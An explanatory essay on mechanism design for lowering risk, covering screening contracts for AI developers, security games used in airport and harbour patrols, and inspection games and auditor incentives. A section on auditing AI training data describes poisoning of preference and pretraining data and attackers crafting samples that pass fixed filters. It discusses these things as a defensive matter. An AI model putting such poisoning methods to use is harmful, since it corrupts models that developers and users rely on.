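# Mechanism design for reducing risk in AI and security

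## What mechanism design is and how it can lower risk in advance

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that deals with choosing rules. Game theory studies situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others do. Most of it predicts how people will behave, given the rules and everyone's aims. A mechanism designer instead starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people, acting on what they privately know, will produce it. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls this the "engineering" side of economic theory.

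A parent who wants to split a cake fairly between two children faces a simple mechanism design problem, since the children may disagree with the parent about which pieces are equal. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) opens with the old solution, in which one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. The child who cuts does so evenly out of self-interest, because the other will take any larger piece, and the parent doesn't need to know how either child values the pieces.

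The theory grew out of a debate, at its height in the 1930s, over whether a central planner could do as well as a market. According to Eric Maskin, the economist Leonid Hurwicz found the terms of that debate too vague to settle anything. In papers from 1960 and 1972, Hurwicz treated markets, plans and everything in between as systems for passing messages, and asked when people would have reason to send true ones. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Maskin and Roger Myerson. Economists have applied the theory to auctions, taxes, public goods and the regulation of companies. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), older work on regulation tended to assume some constraint on the regulator, such as a guaranteed return for the monopolist. Newer models assumed instead that the regulator didn't know the firm's costs, and derived the best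 rule from that. A regulator of AI is in a similar position, because a developer (a company that trains AI models) usually knows more than any outsider about how risky its model is.

Rules lower risk in advance when they change people's incentives before any harm occurs. Forecasting where the next attack will fall leaves the attacker's reasons for attacking unchanged, and repair begins only after the damage is done. A fine that falls due after an accident still counts as prevention if the developer knew of it when deciding how much to spend on safety, but a fine introduced after the accident is too late to prevent it. Incentives can reduce only risks that depend on someone's choices. They cannot affect a flood, but a burglar may respond to penalties or to learning that a guard varies the rounds at random.

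### A choice between two contracts

Suppose a developer's model causes a serious accident in a given year with a chance of either 10% or 1%. The developer knows which. The regulator does not, and asking is no use if a bad answer brings only trouble, since every developer would then answer 1%. So the regulator offers a choice. The developer may pay 3 now and owe nothing more, or pay nothing now and 100 if an accident happens. If it cares only about its average cost, the sums are these:

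| Developer | Pay 3 now | Pay 100 after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Risky (10% chance) | 3 | 10 |
| Safe (1% chance) | 3 | 1 |

Out of self-interest, the risky developer chooses to pay up front and the safe one chooses to take on the liability. Their choices show the regulator which developer is risky, which it could not learn by asking them.

Each part of the example has a standard name. The regulator is the *designer*, who sets the rules; in other settings, the designer could be a security agency or a software vendor. The chance of an accident, which only the developer knows, is the developer's *type*. The pair of contracts is the *mechanism*, a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do or report and what happens as a result. *Screening* means offering terms that lead participants of different types to choose differently and so reveal their types. These terms are *incentive-compatible*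 because each participant does best by telling the truth or following the designer's instructions.

A mechanism must also satisfy a *participation constraint*, which means that joining must leave a participant no worse off than staying out. If the right to operate is worth 20 a year and a developer forfeits it by refusing both contracts, both types of developer will sign. If the right is worth only 2, the risky developer would rather close than pay 3.

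With a penalty of 100, any fee between 1 and 10, not just 3, would separate the two types. Both types would pay a fee below 1, and both would risk the penalty rather than pay a fee above 10. The regulator therefore has to know roughly what kinds of developer exist, but not which kind it is dealing with.

Only one developer is choosing here, so its beliefs about others don't matter. With several participants, incentive compatibility has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger *dominant-strategy* form makes honesty each participant's best choice whatever the others do. The weaker *Bayesian* form requires only that honesty be best on average, given what a participant believes about the others' types and assuming they are honest too. This is easier to achieve, but honesty may no longer be the best choice if those beliefs are wrong or others lie.

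*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example that shows both what a mechanism can gain and how easily it can fail. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20. Each value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between the two. A seller with a value of 0 then expects a profit of 30 from answering honestly and 45 from claiming 80.

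Myerson's remedy is to make exaggeration risky. If just one side reports the value that makes it hard to please (80 for the seller, 20 for the buyer), the trade has only a five-in-six chance of going ahead, at a price equal to that value. Honesty and lying now both bring the seller 33.33 on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. But one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides falls through, and no plan that meets the incentive and participation constraints can lower that rate. The remedy also depends on secrecy, because a seller who learns beforehand that the buyer has reported 100 can expect about 67 from lying and 50 from honesty.

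### The revelation principle

Myerson's claim that no plan can do better covers every possible procedure, including forms of haggling and bluffing that nobody has tried. He can make it because of the *revelation principle*. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. According to the principle, for any equilibrium under any set of rules, some incentive-compatible mechanism, in which people simply report their types, leads to the same result.

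The proof starts with the strategies, bluffs included, that people settle on under the original rules. A trusted mediator then asks each person privately for their true type, works out the move they would have made, and applies the original rules to those moves. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by making a different move in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. A designer looking for the best mechanism can therefore consider only those in which telling the truth is an equilibrium, which is a far smaller set.

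Instead of letting developers choose between the two contracts, the regulator could ask each one for its chance of an accident, charge 3 to a developer that answers 10%, and make one that answers 1% liable for the payment of 100. Stating a type is then equivalent to choosing a contract.

The revelation principle does not guarantee that designers can always learn the truth. If every type bluffs in the same way, the equivalent honest mechanism ignores the reports, and people are truthful in it because their answers make no difference. The same rules may also have other, worse equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the principle does not resolve this problem, which much of Maskin's work addresses.

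### Hidden information and hidden action

So far the chance of an accident has been a fixed fact about the developer. Getting people to report such facts honestly is the problem of hidden information, or *adverse selection*. But the developer can often change that chance in ways the regulator cannot see. This is hidden action, and it leads to *moral hazard*: people take less care when someone else bears the losses or cannot see how much care they take. Myerson's version of incentive compatibility covers both problems, requiring that people have an incentive to report their information honestly and to obey the mechanism's instructions.

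A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Suppose the risky developer could cut its chance of an accident from 10% to 1% by spending 5 a year on testing. If the accident contract were the only one on offer, the developer would test, because testing and an expected penalty of 1 would total 6, compared with an expected penalty of 10 without testing. If the regulator also offers the fee of 3, the developer pays the fee and doesn't test, since it would owe nothing more after an accident. The regulator learns which developer is dangerous but removes that developer's incentive to become safer.

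A fee of 7 would work better. A developer that could reduce its risk would do so, because that would cost 6, and only a developer that couldn't would pay the fee. But the regulator can choose the right fee only if it has some idea of what testing costs.

Myerson finds the same tension on a much larger scale in the old comparison of economic systems. Private ownership gives people a reason to look after the property they manage, but it also gives them divergent interests that make honest communication harder. Collective ownership tends to make honest communication easier but weaken people's reason to look after the property.

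### What happens to the answer afterwards

Information about danger is of little use unless somebody acts on it, but developers may stop revealing it if they expect the regulator to act. In the earlier example, where each developer's accident chance is fixed, suppose the regulator inspects exactly those developers that pay the 3 up front. An inspection costs a developer 8 in staff time and delay, so a risky developer that expects one faces a total cost of 11 under the up-front contract, compared with 10 under the accident contract. It switches to the accident contract, and both types now make the same choice. The regulator's expected revenue from the risky developer rises from 3 to 10, but it no longer knows which developers to inspect.

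Inspections that nobody expected would work once. After that, developers would allow for them.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In the classic case, factory managers in planned economies held output down because a good year brought a harder target the next. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model a planner facing a firm that is one of two types. The planner revises the firm's terms after seeing its first-period output. The firm may still reveal its type, but the planner may have to offer first-period terms that would be a poor choice if the two dealt only once.

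Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allow a whole range of types and get the starker result that no first-period scheme leads every type to reveal itself. A firm that passes for slightly less efficient than it is loses almost nothing in the first period and gets an easier contract in the second. In their model, a regulator able to bind itself would do best to promise the same terms in both periods, regardless of what it learned in the first.

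A safety regulator can hardly follow that advice in full, since the purpose of the exercise was to find the dangerous developers. With two types, the regulator can instead account for the inspection when it sets the price. It cuts the up-front fee from 3 to 1.5 and announces that inspectors will visit everyone who pays it. The up-front contract then costs the risky developer 9.5, including the inspection, which is less than the 10 it would expect to pay under the accident contract. The safe developer stays with the accident contract, at an expected cost of 1. The regulator could also keep the fee at 3 and raise the accident payment from 100 to 120, because the risky developer would then choose between 11 up front and an expected 12 under the accident contract.

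A mechanism includes every later use of the reports it collects, even uses the designer didn't plan. If a regulator may pass a developer's disclosure to prosecutors, publish it, or hand it to a successor with different plans, the developer will treat that possibility as a reason not to disclose.

### Conditions that incentive arguments need

Arguments like this depend on assumptions about the participants, the designer and their environment. The two contracts are simple enough to show where each assumption fails.

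For a mechanism to work, participants have to respond to payoffs. Chremos and Malikopoulos list the standard assumptions that players pursue their own objectives and understand the game well enough to draw every inference from it. The mechanism reveals what participants believe, which may be wrong. A developer whose true accident chance is 10% but who believes it is 1% will choose the accident contract and look safe. Neither contract will influence someone who wants the harm for its own sake, whatever the payoff.

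The designer must also be able to observe the outcomes that trigger payment. If the risky developer can conceal four accidents in five, its expected penalty falls from 10 to 2, which is less than the fee, so it again passes for safe. Hurwicz (2007) generalizes this point in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*. The designer specifies the legal moves, but people play the "true game", which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal. An equilibrium among the legal moves therefore holds only if someone makes the illegal ones unattractive, and that enforcer may also need monitoring.

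Consequences have to be large enough to matter, but a participant's wealth limits how large they can be. A developer with assets of only 20 cannot pay 100. If it is risky, its expected loss under the accident contract is only 2, so it declines to pay 3 up front. The contracts separate the types only if the developer has more than 30 to lose.

The same limit applies to hidden action. In one of Myerson's examples, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, while a negligent one succeeds a quarter of the time but gets private benefits worth 30. Unless the manager can stake at least 40 of his own money, investors cannot pay him enough to make him diligent without making a loss.

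A mechanism also depends on the designer's *commitment*, the ability to announce a policy and have others believe that it will stand. The surprise inspections show what happens without it. Good intentions are weak evidence that a promise will be kept, and a promise is easier to believe when breaking it would hurt the person who made it. Myerson gives the example of a ruler who wants investors to bring in capital but could seize it at any time. With his numbers, an absolute ruler attracts none, while a ruler who accepts political arrangements under which an attempted seizure would bring him down about half the time can attract 52.4 units. The same arrangements also expose him to losing power over false alarms. Laffont and Tirole consider a more ordinary obstacle to commitment, which is that the present administration cannot bind the next one.

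Finally, leaving must not be cheaper than complying. If moving out of the regulator's reach costs 2, the risky developer will leave rather than pay 3, while the safe developer, whose expected cost is 1, will stay and sign.

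## Committing to a random defence against an observant attacker

A security agency rarely has enough guards to cover every target, and a patient attacker can watch where they go. If the guards keep to a routine, the attacker strikes where they are absent. The agency can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing where to send guards at random, with fixed probabilities. An attacker who watches for months may work out how often a guard visits each place, but still can't tell where the guard will be tomorrow.

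The usual model is the *Stackelberg security game*, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, describe a defender with limited resources, an attacker, and a set of targets. The defender commits to a way of allocating guards, and the attacker observes it before picking one target. A target's *coverage probability* is the chance that a guard is there.

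Each target has one payoff for the defender and one for the attacker if the attack meets a guard, and another pair if it doesn't. A guard's presence never makes the defender worse off or the attacker better off. The agency is the mechanism's designer, and its probabilities of guarding each target are the rules. The attacker isn't asked to report anything, so the rules work only by changing the attacker's expected payoff from each attack.

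### Finding the best coverage

Suppose one guard protects two targets. An attacker gains 8 at target A or 4 at target B if the guard is elsewhere, and loses 2 at either if the guard is there. An attacker who knows the guard's habits, but not today's position, can expect these averages:

| Guard's habit | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | −2 | 4 |
| Always at B | 8 | −2 |
| Half the time at each | 3 | 1 |
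| 62.5% at A, 37.5% at B | 1.75 | 1.75 |

If the guard always stands at A, the more valuable target, the attacker can gain 4 by attacking B. If the guard chooses between the targets by tossing a coin every morning, the attacker's best expected payoff falls to 3. The guard does best by making the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. If the guard is at A with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is 8 − 10c at A and 6c − 2 at B. Both equal 1.75 when c is 0.625, and any other value of c raises the payoff at one of the targets.

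That solves the problem if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, but the two sides often value targets differently. Suppose a successful attack costs the defender 20 at A and only 4 at B, while an attack that meets the guard costs nothing. For each target, the defender works out the best coverage that would lead the attacker to choose it. The attacker will choose A only if the guard is there at most 62.5% of the time, which means an average loss of at least 7.5. The attacker will choose B only if the guard is at A at least 62.5% of the time, and the average loss can then be as low as 2.5. The defender prefers the attack on B, so it places the guard at A just over 62.5% of the time, which makes B the better target for the attacker.

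With many targets, the defender solves one such problem for each and keeps the best answer. Each is a linear programme, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Ten guards can stand at a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the defender needs to find only a hundred probabilities, one for each target, because the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there. The defender can then draw daily schedules that match these probabilities.

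### Deterrence and displacement

Neither version of the best schedule prevents the attack, because attacking is still worth 1.75 to a calculating attacker. Moving the attack from A to B is *displacement*. *Deterrence* means that the attacker gives up because no target is worth attacking. To deter the attacker, coverage has to reach 80% at A, where the attacker's payoff of 8 − 10c falls to zero, and 66.7% at B. This takes about 1.47 guards in total, or one guard every day and a second on about 47% of days.

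Zero is the right threshold only if the attacker has nothing to gain elsewhere. Suppose the attacker could gain 2 by attacking an airport in another city. Coverage of just over 60% at A and 33.3% at B, which one guard can provide, would then be enough to send the attacker there instead. Attacks at the first airport would stop, and its managers might report a success, because a local count of attacks can't show whether the attacker gave up or moved to another target.

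Displacement may still be worthwhile, as when it turns a possible loss of 20 into a possible loss of 4. Officials at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects air travel, studied "threat shifting" from 2018 to 2021, according to a later update to *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They wanted to learn how to cause shifts that favoured the defence by changing how visible, frequent, credible, avoidable or predictable their security measures were.

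### When moving first stops the attack

Guards cost money, so a defender may prefer to accept some attacks. Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, work out when it pays to deter them all. Their attacker can hit one facility at a fixed cost, and a guard who is present always stops the attack. A facility is *vulnerable* if the damage from a successful attack exceeds the cost of attacking. To deter the attacker completely, the defender must cover every vulnerable facility with a probability of at least

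(damage − cost of attack) ÷ damage.

Damages of 10 and 6 and an attack cost of 2 reproduce the two-target example, with the same thresholds of 80% and 66.7%. Wu and Amin compare a defender who moves first, in full view, with one who chooses at the same moment as the attacker. With these numbers, their formulas give three cases, depending on what it costs to guard one target:

| Cost of guarding a target | Both sides choose at once | Defender moves first |
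|---|---|---|
| Below 3.75 | Coverage of 80% and 66.7%; some chance of attack | Same coverage; no attack |
| 3.75 to 5.625 | Coverage of 40% and 0%; certain attack | Coverage of 80% and 66.7%; no attack |
| 5.625 to 10 | Coverage of 40% and 0%; certain attack | Same coverage; certain attack |

Above 10, guards cost more than any damage they could prevent, and the defender posts none.

When both sides choose at once, the defender cannot deter every attack. If the attacker were sure to stay away, the defender would save money by removing the guards, and attacking would then be worthwhile. At a guarding cost of 3, the attacker strikes A 30% of the time and B 50% of the time, and the defender's total expected cost is 6. If the defender moves first with exactly the same coverage, the attacks stop and the total cost falls to 4.4, all of it for guards. The gain comes entirely from the defender's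 commitment to keep paying for guards even though no one attacks. Inspectors who cannot make that commitment face the outcome in the middle column.

When the defender moves first, the chance of an attack is either zero or one. Covering all but one of the vulnerable facilities does not prevent an attack, though it may divert it to a facility where the defender would lose less. The defender can also make attacking harder. If locks or walls raised the cost of an attack from 2 to 7, B would no longer be vulnerable, and A would need only 30% coverage.

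### What the deployments measured

Several US agencies have used software based on these games. Attacks on airports and ports are too rare for a useful comparison of their number before and after the software was adopted, so evaluators have mostly measured schedules, staff costs and opinions.

Los Angeles International Airport uses a program called ARMOR to draw random times and places for road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR grew out of a thesis by Praveen Paruchuri at the University of Southern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Software enlisted in airport security* quotes his statement of the problem, that police must commit to a policy which "adversaries may observe and exploit". Before ARMOR, police often moved checkpoints predictably from week to week, according to Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008), so the earlier practice was a weak baseline.

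The airport's savings are the best documented. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, estimates a benefit of about $32 million over ten years, against costs of about $1 million. About 95% of the benefit comes from cutting four patrol teams to two. The rest is the value of extra drug and weapon seizures. That part of the calculation seems careless, because Maya enters $130,000 a year for 15 extra drug seizures worth $1,000 each, which would total only $15,000. The $32 million excludes the value of any attacks prevented.

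Maya classes the result as a cost saving at the same level of risk, which is right only if the risk did stay the same. USC Viterbi, USC's engineering school, promised that the program would give the same overall coverage as ordinary scheduling, but unpredictably. Two teams can hardly provide the coverage of four, though in theory they could provide the same security. In the two-target example, the attacker gains 4 if a guard always stands at A, and also if the guard comes to A on a random 40% of days and otherwise stays at home. Unpredictability can therefore replace more than half of the staff, provided that attackers were exploiting the old routine. Maya's calculation rests on the untested assumption that unpredictability made up for having fewer teams.

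The largest claimed benefit is for scheduling federal air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights. In *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) put the median net benefit of IRIS, the program that helps assign them, at $530 million, on a cost of under $2 million. The underlying analysis, by Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, relies on an assumption of rationality to value relative gains in security when the absolute level is unknown. They report large uncertainty about how much the risk fell. GAO found in 2017 that the TSA had no information on whether air marshals deter attacks, although deterrence was one of their main purposes and the service cost about $800 million a year. Without that information, nobody can confidently say what better scheduling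 is worth.

The US Coast Guard has used a program called PROTECT to schedule harbour patrols in Boston since 2011. The Coast Guard reports in *Game Theory* that the new schedules eliminated the patterns of the old ones and sent more patrols to high-value sites. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) compared the program's schedules with ones made by people, and had a team play the attacker and assess the patrols. Mock attackers are a better test than a simulation because they may notice things that the model leaves out. However, they risked nothing if they were wrong, and they assessed patrols at only one port.

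Later figures for PROTECT are weaker evidence. Maya's estimate of $35.5 million in net benefits combines six years of past use with four years of expected use. *Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects* (Byrd, Maya and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% improvement in operations, but that number is the opinion of two people trying out a new questionnaire, one of whom was the former director of the centre that had funded PROTECT.

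Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. They cite Farrow and von Winterfeldt, and *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (von Winterfeldt, Farrow and colleagues, 2020). Both use benefit-cost models rather than budget audits. The airport's staffing cut, which accounts for about $30 million, is the clearest case of an agency actually spending less. Much of this work comes from one USC research centre, which developed the airport and harbour programs and then helped to value them. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they selected, but they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how an agency performed before it had the new tool.

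Kim and colleagues also list wildlife and fisheries protection among the uses of security games, but give no results from the field. Poaching is common enough to count, so it should be a better test of these games than terrorism. But rangers find more snares where they patrol more, so a rise in snares found may mean better detection, and a fall may mean that poachers have moved.

### What the attacker sees, wants and works out

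The model assumes that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities exactly, though real attackers know less. Kim and colleagues regard this assumption as cautious, since a policy that withstands an attacker who has learned part of it will probably withstand one who has learned less. Their reasoning holds when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. If the guard is at A 62.5% of the time, an attacker who doesn't know where the guard is that day can have an expected gain of at most 1.75.

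The assumption is less cautious when the defender relies on steering the attack. In the case where the defender loses 20 from a successful attack at A and 4 from one at B, the plan works only if the attacker notices how often the guard is at A. An attacker who wrongly believes the guard splits the time equally will choose A, and the defender's expected loss will be 7.5 instead of 2.5. Wu and Amin mention earlier work in which noise in the attacker's observations removes the first mover's advantage altogether.

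So a defender who wants to deter or steer attackers has reason to publish the probabilities but keep each day's draw secret. If the draw leaks, the attacker gains 4 on days when the guard is at A and 8 on other days, an average of 5.5, which is worse for the defender than keeping the guard at A every day.

The model also assumes that the attacker's payoffs are known, although attackers have good reason to hide them. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object to this and to the related assumption of *common knowledge*, under which each side knows what the other believes and knows that the other knows it. Their alternative, *adversarial risk analysis*, solves the problem for the defender alone. The defender states a probability distribution for everything it doesn't know about the attacker, such as how much the attacker values each target and how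 it estimates the odds. A computer draws one set of values from these distributions, finds the attacker's best action given those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast probability of each action is the share of draws in which it is best. The defender then chooses the action with the best expected result under this forecast.

Suppose, for example, that the defender is unsure whether an unguarded A is worth 8 or 16 to the attacker. If it is worth 16, the attacker will prefer A unless it is guarded at least 75% of the time. Guarding A 75% of the time leads the attacker to choose B whichever value is right, and the defender's expected loss is 3. Guarding A 62.5% of the time gives an expected loss of 2.5 if A is worth 8, but 7.5 if it is worth 16. The higher coverage is therefore better if the defender thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A is worth 16.

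Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, apply the method to employees who might steal data or do other damage. The organization puts safeguards in place, the insider sees them and decides whether to attack, and the organization responds. They point out that strict safeguards can make staff feel distrusted and lead them to ignore procedures or get around them. Standard security games leave out this effect, because in them a guard can only make an attack less attractive.

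Finally, the attacker in the model always picks the best target. PROTECT instead used a model called *quantal response*, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones. In the two-target case, 62.5% coverage of A makes the targets equally attractive, so this attacker is as likely to hit A as B. The defender's expected loss is then 5, twice what it had planned for. Suppose that when one target is better by x, the odds of choosing it are e^(x/2) to 1. Raising A's coverage to 80% makes B better by 2.8, so the attacker chooses A only about one time in five, and the expected loss drops to about 3.4. In simulations by An and colleagues, schedules based on quantal response performed better under real-world uncertainties than schedules that assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

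Adversarial risk analysis can also include this doubt. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions *concept uncertainty*, and they let the analyst consider several possibilities. They concede that every version takes considerable effort, and that forecasting what the opponent will do is the hardest part. Terrorism offers few past attacks to check such a forecast against. Considering several possibilities may reflect the analyst's uncertainty better than a single guess at the attacker's payoffs, but a defender whose beliefs are badly wrong will still guard the wrong places. And if an attacker profits even when caught, no amount of coverage will deter the attack.

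### Allocating audits of AI models and their training data

Kim and colleagues propose treating checks on AI as a security game. Like the defender in such a game, AI developers have too few inspectors to check everything that might go wrong, and some of the people who could cause harm can learn what the inspectors look at. The players are the people and institutions around a model, not the model itself.

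Its clearest application is protecting training data. Developers often pay annotators to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer the annotators prefer. A dishonest annotator can submit false preferences to change the model's behaviour. According to studies that Kim and colleagues cite, corrupting 1% to 5% of this preference data can noticeably change a model's output. In the much larger body of text used for initial training, around 250 planted examples can be enough, whatever the model's size. Most defences filter the data by fixed rules, and an attacker can learn to submit data that passes them. Kim and colleagues propose that developers instead commit to random audits, weighted towards the samples that most influence the model and the annotators with unusual records.

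The order of events differs from that at an airport. Kim and colleagues note in their preprint that the attacker has to act first here, because the auditor can only inspect data that already exists. The developer still counts as committing first, provided it fixes the audit policy in advance and annotators have some idea of it.

Random audits might work even if they cover little of the data. If an attacker needs 250 bad examples and the auditor checks a random 1% of the data, the chance of inspecting at least one bad example is about 92%. If the auditor recognizes only one bad example in ten, the chance of catching any falls to about 22%. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the checks, and Kim and colleagues warn that weaker AI models, which might do the checks cheaply, could miss subtle corruption. Detection must also have consequences for the attacker. An annotator can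 lose a job, but an anonymous person who plants text on a public website loses little when a developer deletes it.

The proposal would also use the game to divide reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. Coding errors may be more frequent and medical errors more harmful, so the areas resemble targets of different value. After release, a company could use the game to decide which of its models should handle which tasks. In both uses, the "attacker" may be a person looking for weak spots or may stand for uncertainty about where the model will fail. Heavy testing may deter a person from targeting an area, but accidental faults do not respond to the audit policy. Planning as if such faults will occur in the least-tested area is only a precaution, and it could draw reviewers away from the areas where failures are most likely.

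Payoffs are also harder to estimate than in physical security. An airport can list its terminals and roughly rank the harm from an attack on each. An AI developer would need to know how much a corrupted sample changes a model's behaviour, while annotators may collude and the data keep changing. There is no fixed list of tasks for AI models, and some failures appear only when several steps or models combine. Kim and colleagues list all of these as open problems. They presented the idea in a conference track for speculative proposals, without trying it on real audits, and call for test environments. Their evidence that the approach works in practice comes from the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard programs, where no one has measured a change in attackers' behaviour.

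## Inspection of developers and the incentives of inspectors

An inspector of an AI developer often arrives after the developer has decided how careful to be. Unlike an airport guard, whose presence can stop an attack, the inspector then prevents harm only if the developer expected the inspection and feared the result. Inspectors also have their own interests. One who expects to find nothing would rather not make the trip, and one who depends on the developer for work may prefer to find nothing.

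### The inspection game

Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping a safety test before a release, and pays a fine of 40 if an inspector catches it. Each inspection costs the inspector 2, and each catch is worth 8 to the inspector. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

As when a defender and an attacker choose at the same time, an inspector who was sure of compliance would not inspect, and the developer would then break the rule. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its two choices. If the inspector inspects with probability q, the developer gains 10 − 40q on average from breaking the rule, which is zero when q is 25%. If the developer breaks the rule with probability v, the inspector gains 8v − 2 on average from inspecting, which is zero when v is also 25%.

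Doubling the fine to 80 halves the inspection rate, because 12.5% is now enough to make the developer indifferent. Violations stay at 25%, since their rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which haven't changed. This is the *paradox of penalties*. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use the same game to train AI models and give its equilibrium in a general form, which also allows for a cost to the inspector of bothering someone who has complied:

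- inspection rate = gain from violating ÷ fine
- violation rate = (cost of inspecting + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (reward per catch + cost of a false alarm)

| Change to the example | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Fine rises from 40 to 80 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Gain from violating rises from 10 to 20 | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of inspecting falls from 2 to 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reward per catch rises from 8 to 16 | 25% | 12.5% |
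| A false alarm costs the inspector 4 | 25% | 50% |

So a government that wants fewer violations should make inspection cheaper or more rewarding, and should be slow to blame inspectors for fruitless visits.

People in laboratory experiments follow only half of this logic. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, had students play a version of the game with mild and severe punishments. Inspectors inspected less when punishment was severe, as the theory predicts, but violations also fell, which the theory does not predict. Goeree and Holt (2001) found a similar pattern in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, using matching pennies, a game with the same circular structure. They raised one player's payoff for one outcome from 80 to 320. In theory, that player should still have chosen each side half the time, but 96% of people in that role chose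 the side with the larger prize.

People seem to respond to their own payoffs more directly than the equilibrium predicts, so higher fines probably deter some violations, though part of the effect is lost because inspectors inspect less. Agarwal and colleagues add that the equilibrium isn't stable when both sides adjust gradually, so real inspection and violation rates may never settle at the calculated values.

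### Inspectors who profit from violations

An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate avoids the paradox. If the announced rate is 26%, cutting the corner costs the developer 10.4 on average and gains it only 10, so it complies. Heavier fines now help. With a fine of 80, any rate above 12.5% is enough to make the developer comply, so the inspector can halve its costs.

But the inspector may not want to announce such a rate. The 8 in the example could be a bonus for each catch, or it could be a loss that the inspector suffers from each violation that goes unnoticed. Both readings give the same equilibrium without commitment. With commitment they lead to opposite choices:

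| Inspector's average result | No commitment | Rate just above 25%, nobody violates | Rate just below 25%, everybody violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 8 per catch | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Loses 8 per missed violation | −2 | −0.5 | −6.5 |

An inspector who bears the harm from violations will inspect enough to deter them. An inspector paid bonuses for catching violations does best by inspecting slightly too little to deter them, so that there are always some to catch. Whoever is responsible for the harm therefore has to set the inspection rate or pay the inspector in some other way.

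The bonus also has to be large enough to deter bribery. A developer facing a fine of 40 would pay up to 40 for the inspector's silence, and the inspector gives up only 8 by keeping quiet. If the fine doubles, the developer would pay up to 80. Agarwal and colleagues recall an older proposal in law and economics to pay enforcers enough that collusion isn't worth the risk. A bonus of 40 per catch would do that here, and in the equilibrium without commitment it would also cut violations to 5%, but it would give inspectors a strong reason to invent violations.

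A cheaper remedy is to check the inspector's work. If someone repeats one inspection in five, a corrupt inspector has a 20% chance of exposure. The bribe can bring at most 32 more than the honest bonus, so a penalty worth more than 160, such as the loss of a licence, would keep the inspector honest. Rewarding employees who report violations would raise the chance of exposure.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

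An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these remedies together. Polluting plants there had to submit reports from private environmental auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years.

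At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Every auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams did *back-checks*, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the back-checks earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

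Pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the plants that polluted most. This result is more important than the better reports, because reports protect people only if plants respond to them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and power, but it kept such sanctions mainly for extreme cases, which may explain why the worst polluters responded most.

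The researchers changed assignment, pay and checking together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of each. A government that copied only the central pool might see a much smaller benefit.

The same four economists also tested more frequent inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that extra inspections by the Gujarat regulator, assigned to plants at random, raised compliance only slightly. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they suspected most. In the economists' model, inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random visits guard against bribery and predictable routines, but they make no use of what an honest inspector already knows.

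### Private regulators for AI companies

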